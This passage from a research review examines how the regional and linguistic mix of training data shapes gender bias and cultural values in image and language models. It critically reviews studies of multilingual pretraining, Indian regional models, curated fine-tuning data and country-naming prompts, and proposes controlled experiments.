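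The researchers then checked whether models had picked up such patterns for gender. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", they took the dataset's single-gender pictures and calculated the share that showed women. They compared this share with how much more closely a CLIP model trained on the dataset linked the word to pictures of women than of men. A straight line fitted to the two measures explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's associations, depending on the test pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, trained on related data, the figure was about 64%.

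This is good evidence that models absorb attitudes from what appears together in their data. But the study did not change the data, and most large web datasets probably have similar imbalances, so the match does not prove that these particular pictures were the cause. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared with people who were not white.

If associations depend on proportions, adding more data in the same proportions should leave them unchanged, and Wang and colleagues found that it did. Their largest model, asked to label random pictures as "male" or "female", chose "male" 85.0% of the time when trained on 10 billion pairs and 86.6% when trained on 100 billion. Its associations between gender and occupations, such as secretary and manager, did not improve either. These results show only that adding more data cannot fix bias, so they don't rule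 out fixing it by changing the proportions.

Rebalancing the seven languages moved the large model's preference for "male" about 3 points closer to an even split at all three dataset sizes. The CLIP filter had a larger effect, leaving the preference 14 points from an even split instead of 31. Neither change was aimed at gender. A preference for one label over another is very different from a moral view, but these are the only results here in which changing the data changed something like an attitude.

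The regional mix of the training data therefore probably affects the values of a pretrained language model too, since text models also learn from what appears together in their data. The image experiments cannot show how large this effect is or whether it persists after post-training.

### Tests of values in models that take pictures

Newer models accept both pictures and text and can answer questions about values directly. Several projects have started to test them:

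- ***Beyond Words* (2025)** combines World Values Survey questions with pictures that represent a country's culture.
- ***ValueGround* (2026)** names a country and asks a survey question, but gives the possible answers as pictures. A model with a stable idea of that country's values should choose the same answer as it does in words.
- ***Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026)** changes the cultural setting of a picture while keeping the person's race, age and gender constant. It reports failures that depend on the person's race and that an average score would hide.

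All three use a country's name or a picture to indicate whose values the model should consider. This makes them better tests of whether a model can represent a particular group than of its default answers. They also examine existing models, so they cannot show whether the data mix causes a difference.

A fairer set of pictures also may not change the advice a chatbot gives. Many models that take pictures join an image encoder to a language model, which writes the answer. Wang and colleagues joined their encoders to one such model, PaliGemma, and found that using more image data did not consistently improve results across its tasks. In one setup, the average score was 73.6 with the 1-billion encoder, 72.7 with the 10-billion encoder and 73.9 with the 100-billion encoder. These tasks did not test values, and few tested culture, so a benefit there could have gone unnoticed.

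Uneven image data probably matters most when a user's question depends on a picture. If a model mistakes a modest but ordinary home for a neglected one, it may give the homeowner condescending advice, whatever values it learned from text. Speech could have a broader effect, because developers can transcribe it and add it to a text corpus. The corpus would then include people who talk online but rarely write, though only if their recordings are in the data.

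### An experiment for text

Researchers already train language models on different mixes, but they usually test ability. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models on 100 billion tokens covering between 25 and 400 languages. When languages kept their natural proportions, adding more of them hardly affected the models' English. Accuracy on a reading test was 38.2% with 25 languages and 37.3% with 400. With sampling that gave smaller languages a larger share, the scores were 33.7% and 31.2%. *Marco-MoE* (2026) found that adding artificially generated cultural documents to a text corpus improved local cultural knowledge. These studies suggest that the data mix affects the knowledge and ability of language models, much as it affects image models.

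*LECAT* (2026) comes closer to testing attitudes. The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on simple stories with added statements about invented groups, for example that "valins" are poor. Since the groups do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from the added text. The same method could show how many statements it takes to establish an attitude, and whether a minority of dissenting texts would preserve a second view.

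A full test could copy the design of *No Filter*. Researchers would train one language model on English text only, another on worldwide text, and a third on the same worldwide text translated into English. All three datasets would have the same number of tokens and distinct documents, so differences in repetition would not affect the comparison. The researchers would train each model from several random starting points and measure its values before and after identical post-training.

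The pretrained models might not answer a survey coherently. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by turning survey questions into everyday dilemmas with two possible responses and comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Khan and colleagues found that forcing a choice can exaggerate a weak preference, but it would do so for every version of the model, so comparing the versions would still be informative.

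The researchers would not need many runs. If chance differences between runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 units on the cultural map, three runs of each version would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 units, roughly a ninth of GPT-4o's distance from Jordan.

Size is a bigger obstacle. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) examines why experiments with small data mixtures often fail to predict results at full scale. If Telugu makes up 1% of the mix, a run of 10 billion tokens needs 100 million tokens of Telugu, while a run of 10 trillion needs 100 billion. The small model might train on each document once and the large one many times. The researchers would need to match the amount of repetition or run the experiment at several sizes.

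If worldwide text changed a model's values even after translation into English, the cause would have to be what people in other regions write, not just the language they use. If it changed them only in the original languages, language would be the main cause. If the versions differed before post-training but gave the same answers afterwards, the coverage view would hold for pretrained models but not for the assistants people use.

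## Can curated data correct the values of a language model?

Training a model on data designed to do so can move its survey answers towards those of a chosen country. Improving a model's ability in a language, or fine-tuning it for one region, has not done this reliably. Most of the successes come from tests that closely resemble the training data, and naming the country in the prompt often has a similar effect without further training.

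### More languages in pretraining

Developers can act earliest in pretraining, by adding text in more languages. If values come with the text, a model that is better at Danish should also better reflect what Danes think. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural* with three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's models, all now old, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

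The researchers told each model to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and to write down their replies. The prompt named no country, so its language was the only clue to who these people were. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and they then correlated the share in favour on each topic with the share among real survey respondents.

Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched people's values better in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the link was positive and significant only in English. In Dutch it was negative, so the models that were better at Dutch matched Dutch speakers' values less well. The study therefore found an inconsistent correlation between language ability and cultural alignment, though Sahu and colleagues cite it as finding none. It had only three models per family, and OpenAI changed much more than language skills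 between releases.

None of the models matched people closely. The best correlations were about 0.4, while the countries' own answers mostly correlate with each other at between 0.7 and 0.95. Some of this shortfall is noise, because the models' replies varied a lot from one attempt to the next, and that lowers any correlation:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(self-consistency).

Self-consistency here is the correlation between a model's repeated answers. A model with a true correlation of 0.8 and a self-consistency of 0.25 would have a measured correlation of only 0.4. Rystrøm and colleagues found that self-consistency predicted a good match better than language ability did.

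In Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than they matched local people. Three did in Danish and none did in Portuguese. Dutch has several times as many speakers as Danish, so the number of speakers alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Language ability is a rough indicator of what a model was trained on. A model can become fluent in Dutch from translated pages, or by transferring what it learned from English, and neither adds the opinions of Dutch people. The study is therefore good evidence that fluency does not guarantee local values, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if developers added a lot of text by local people.

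### Models built for one region

Several countries now have their own language models, which developers often make by training a global model further on local text. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for India with six global ones.

None of the twelve models landed in the same quarter of the cultural map as India. When the researchers asked the questions in English without naming a country, the United States was closer to India than any of the six Indian models was. Under some other prompts, Sarvam-M, the best of the six, was closer to India than the United States was. But its developers had built it from Mistral 3.1, a global model that was even closer to India.

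The researchers also used 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans disagree. They measured each model's lean as

lean = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity of India to US),

where +1 is fully Indian and −1 fully American. No model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, further towards America than the model it came from. For example, 53% of Indian respondents said that military rule would be a good way to govern the country, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad". Many developers would want that answer whatever Indians think, so some of the gap may be deliberate.

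Regional training did not reliably add cultural knowledge either. The table shows how accurately four Indian models, and the global models they are based on, answered questions about Indian and American customs.

| Global model → Indian model | Indian questions | American questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
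| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Agarwal and colleagues report nearly all of these changes as statistically significant, but they asked only 46 Indian questions, 120 times each. A change of two points is about one question, so only Gajendra's loss looks large enough to take seriously. It is safer to conclude that regional training made little difference to the other three.

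In a separate experiment on writing rather than survey answers, 115 Indians wrote short essays on subjects such as their favourite festival, some with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions made the essays more Westernised or exoticised.

A local model might miss local values for several reasons. At least four of the six inherited their pretraining from a global model, and the later training may have been too small to change much. Text in Hindi may also be a translation of something an American wrote. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, discussed below, cites an experiment by Jinnai in which English data reflecting Japanese moral norms worked better than Japanese data reflecting Western ones. Even original Hindi web pages come from people who write online, while the surveys try to represent everyone.

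Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded data, especially in pretraining. That is plausible, but they did not compare models that differed only in their pretraining data. Their results show that the usual way of making a regional model doesn't work well, but not whether pretraining on Indian text from the start would.

### Selecting and labelling fine-tuning data

A developer who cannot collect new data could make better use of existing data. Sahu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, using the tags that had shown how little cultural content post-training data contains. Both methods used the same dataset of 3.1 million items, made by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages.

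In the first test, the researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model that had already been through post-training, on only the 15% of items with cultural content. In the second, they trained the pretrained version of the model on the whole dataset, once as it was and once with labels for each item's cultural category, subject, task, place and language. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

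| Test | Tiny Aya Global | After cultural items only | Pretrained model after all items | Same, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| Cultural facts (BLEnD) | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| General knowledge (GlobalMMLU) | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

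Selecting cultural items improved scores by 0.2 points on social norms but lowered them by 5.0 points on mathematics. Labelling improved scores by 8.0 points on social norms and 6.0 points on bias, but lowered them by 1.0 point on cultural facts.

The earlier two-group example suggests why labels might help where selection fails. If each document has a label, a model can learn each group's views separately instead of blending them, and no documents need to be discarded. Selection increases the amount of cultural text but doesn't identify whose culture each item describes, and the model may lose skills that the discarded items would have helped it keep.

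The labels also appear at the start of each training answer, so the model learns to identify its setting before it replies. The researchers removed the labels from half of the prompts so that the model would not depend on users to supply them. But a label adds no facts about a culture, which may be why the score on cultural facts did not improve.

These results do not show which method is better, because the two tests started from different models. Tiny Aya Global had already been post-trained on a larger and better mix of data, so it had less to gain. Selecting cultural items may not have caused its loss in mathematics. The pretrained model also scored 55.1 after training on the full dataset, so the translated data itself may be poor for mathematics. Fine-tuning Tiny Aya Global on a random 15% of the items would have distinguished between the two explanations.

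It is also unclear which labels produced the gain, since a label for the task or the language might help as much as one for culture. Even with the gain, the labelled model was almost 20 points behind Tiny Aya Global on the bias test.

None of the five tests measures a model's own values. NormAd, which comes closest, uses situations such as a guest in India eating with her left hand to test whether a model can tell if the behaviour is acceptable there. A model can answer correctly and still give every user the same advice about marriage.

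Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried selecting data by its linguistic features instead of its subject in *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*. They fine-tuned three models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese datasets and tested them on cultural knowledge, norms and values. Choosing texts with a rich vocabulary gave the most consistent results, while choosing for similar meaning or surface variety often made no difference or did harm. The features associated with good results also varied greatly between models. With only nine Arabic datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant in a single test. The researchers ran many tests, so some of these patterns are probably due to chance.

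### Data made to teach a culture's values

Purpose-built data has worked better. In *CAReDiO*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write and refine training samples for a given culture, and try to get the most out of a small number of them. Each sample should be representative, reflecting beliefs that are central to the culture and widely shared in it, and distinctive, capturing something that related cultures do not share.

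The method is to look for beliefs that are common in a country but much less common elsewhere, such as one that 70% of people hold there and 20% hold elsewhere. Teaching a model a belief that 95% hold in both places would be accurate but would not make the model more local. A belief that 5% hold there and 1% hold elsewhere is distinctive, but teaching it would misrepresent most people in the country. A good subject for this method is what a man should give a woman when they marry, because the expected answer is a betrothal gift in some places and an equal share in the couple's property in others.

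Yao and colleagues made a dataset for 15 cultures this way, and people rated it more accurate and more relevant to each culture than earlier datasets. The *CAReDiO* (2025) preprint reports that four models trained with the method averaged 56% to 58% over 14 countries on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from international opinion surveys. GPT-5 averaged 46%, and all four models beat it in every country.

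Their average lead over GPT-5 was largest for three of the countries that GPT-5 represented worst, at about 30 points for Singapore and 14 each for China and Russia. It was about 7 to 9 points for the other countries, and the gap between the United States and Nigeria stayed at about 9. The scores seem to be the percentage of questions answered correctly, since every score for Singapore matches a whole number of correct answers out of 62. If "correct" means the country's most common answer, a model could score 100% and never express a minority view. Choosing beliefs that are both widely shared and unusual might even encourage models to leave out minority views, by teaching them a more uniform and exotic version of each country than the real one.

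*PLURAL* (2026) tries to keep the disagreement. It uses the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European sister study, and turns people's answers into about 500,000 preference triplets for 20 countries. Each triplet contains a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply, which is the format preference optimisation needs. For example, a respondent's wish for more respect for authority might become a question about a teenager who defies her father, with a reply that backs the father ranked above one that backs the teenager.

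Writing both replies deliberately avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues found in ordinary preference data, where the replies often share the same values. According to *PLURAL*, the triplets preserve differences within countries as well as between them. A model trained on them may still lose those differences, because preference optimisation can turn a majority view into a near-certain answer.

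In the best case, training on the triplets reduced the average error in matching a country's cultural profile by 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. More persuasively, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, who did not know which model had written each reply, judged the trained models' replies more representative of their national values.

This is the only test of the two methods' trained models that goes beyond questionnaires. *CAReDiO* at least used surveys that were not the source of its samples, but a model could learn to answer questionnaires as a Nigerian would without learning to give advice that way. Human judges are also imperfect, because someone asked whether a reply represents Indian values may prefer one that sounds conspicuously Indian, as a stereotype would.

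### Correcting the groups a model represents worst

A developer could find the people whose answers a model gets most wrong and train it on those people's answers, instead of teaching it a whole culture. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tried this in September 2026 with Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, and a Chinese Qwen model with 4 billion. The researchers described 63 kinds of people by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model how important God would be to each of them on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the spread of 100 answers with the spread among real respondents in China, Slovakia and the United States.

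They then fine-tuned each model on the five groups it matched worst. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and training took less than 15 minutes. The training data came from the same survey but left out every question about religion, so the question about God tested whether the model had learned something more general.

Before the training, the five groups Bielik matched worst were all American, and its mismatch with them fell by 16.8% on average. But its mismatch with the Chinese groups rose by 50.2%, and the five groups it matched worst afterwards were all older Chinese people. The five groups Qwen matched worst before the training were all Chinese, and the training worsened its match with four of them while improving its match with Americans.

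The models may have learned more about how to use a ten-point scale than about anyone's culture, which is a simpler explanation than the researchers' conclusion that Bielik learned cultural patterns that carried over to religion. Both models' answers for their target groups moved up the scale, although one had trained on American data and the other on Chinese data, and Americans are fairly religious while Chinese people mostly are not. A general drift towards higher numbers would bring Bielik closer to Americans and Slovaks and take it further from the Chinese, and it would do much the same to Qwen, which is roughly what happened.

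The 50.2% increase in mismatch sounds worse than it is, because Bielik had matched the Chinese groups well before the training. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, their average mismatch rose from 0.17 to 0.25, about the same as the Slovak groups' average before the training. Still, the average mismatch over all 63 groups rose slightly, by about 0.013, so the training did more harm than good.

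Training on every group at once might prevent this, since the model would also see cases where a low answer is right. The training pairs would also need to change. They included only each group's most common answer, so even a model that learned them perfectly would not reflect disagreement within a group.

### Naming a country in the prompt

Any of these methods should be compared with prompting, which needs no training. Liu and colleagues found that naming a country and using its language both bring a model's answers closer to those of the country's people. They also tried adding five examples of how people in that country had answered other questions.

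Their match scores can be converted into the share of the original mismatch that each prompt removed. Naming the country and using its language removed an average of 25% of the mismatch for China and 23% for Germany across eight models. Adding the five examples raised these figures to 34% and 31%. These reductions are at least as large as those from fine-tuning, but the comparison is loose because the studies used different questions and models. The prompts in the Bielik experiment also already described the respondent, so its 16.8% came on top of whatever prompting had achieved.

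Prompting changed the Indian models much less. Naming India, translating the questions into Hindi, or translating the instructions as well shifted their average lean by only 0.02 to 0.06 on the scale from −1 to +1. Most of these models were much smaller than the ones Liu and colleagues tested, and small models may be worse at taking on a role. The method could also matter, because Liu and colleagues asked models for percentages while Agarwal and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model, and models often describe a population better than they imitate it.

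The main limitation of prompting is that someone has to do it. A developer could automate this by adding the user's country to every conversation, but Pourdavood found that naming a country barely changed Claude's advice. If that is typical, prompting mostly helps people who want a model to imitate a population, such as survey researchers. Fine-tuning would then be worthwhile if it changed the advice ordinary users get by default, but few of these studies measured that.

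### Whether late data can undo early data

Most of these remedies come after pretraining because training takes less compute then. They can work only if late data can make up for what was missing earlier. In image models, late data could partly fill the gap, but a late switch to English data also erased much of what the models had learned from worldwide data.

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*. They trained the same small model from scratch several times on 1.2 trillion tokens. In one run, the first half of training used a tenth of the usual data, repeated ten times. In another, a language model had rewritten the data for the first half in more common words and more standard forms, which removed much of its variety. Every run used the same diverse data in the second half.

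The researchers judged recovery from the model's weights, the grids of numbers that make up most of its parameters. They counted how many grids had a statistical pattern that often goes with good training. By the end, 78.6% of the grids had this pattern in the model that had diverse data throughout, compared with 81.3% in the one with repeated data and 77.2% in the one with rewritten data. Zou and colleagues conclude that later data can undo the effects of repetition but not a loss of variety.

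If that were true of values, it would be a strong argument for acting early, because a strict quality filter does something close to rewriting text into standard forms. But the final gap between 78.6% and 77.2% is about three grids out of 224. The model with repeated data differed from the standard one by twice as much in the other direction, and nobody takes that as evidence that repetition helps. The irregularities that the researchers found in the deeper layers of the model with rewritten data are somewhat better evidence. Even so, none of this shows that the model's answers were narrower, let alone its values.

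Other evidence suggests that data added late in training can change a model's default opinions very quickly. Bhatia and colleagues saw stances shift within the first tenth of fine-tuning, and Bielik's answers moved after 1,180 examples. But late data probably can't teach a model how a group thinks with so few examples if the model never learned it earlier. This would explain why fine-tuning can easily make a model sound more religious but has trouble making it more religious for Americans and less religious for the Chinese.

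### How to compare the remedies

With a few additions, the experiment proposed for text in the previous section would also test these remedies. Researchers would pretrain two versions of a model that differ only in their regional mix, one with the usual small share of, say, Indian and Nigerian text and one with a much larger share, then give both identical post-training. A third version would be pretrained on the usual mix and get the extra local documents at the end, so it would be trained on the same local text as the second version, but later.

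The tests could combine survey questions with requests for advice, as in the study proposed earlier to check whether the measured values are real. The survey questions would have to cover subjects the fine-tuning left out, and people in India and Nigeria would judge the advice. The researchers would also test countries for which nobody had tried to improve the model, since the Bielik results show that a gain for one group can hide a loss for another. Asking each question many times would show whether the model still expressed minority views.

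If the second version gave more local advice than the first, and the third gave less than the second, developers would have to change pretraining, and most current remedies would come too late. If the third version gave as much local advice as the second, developers could fix existing models at a small fraction of the cost.
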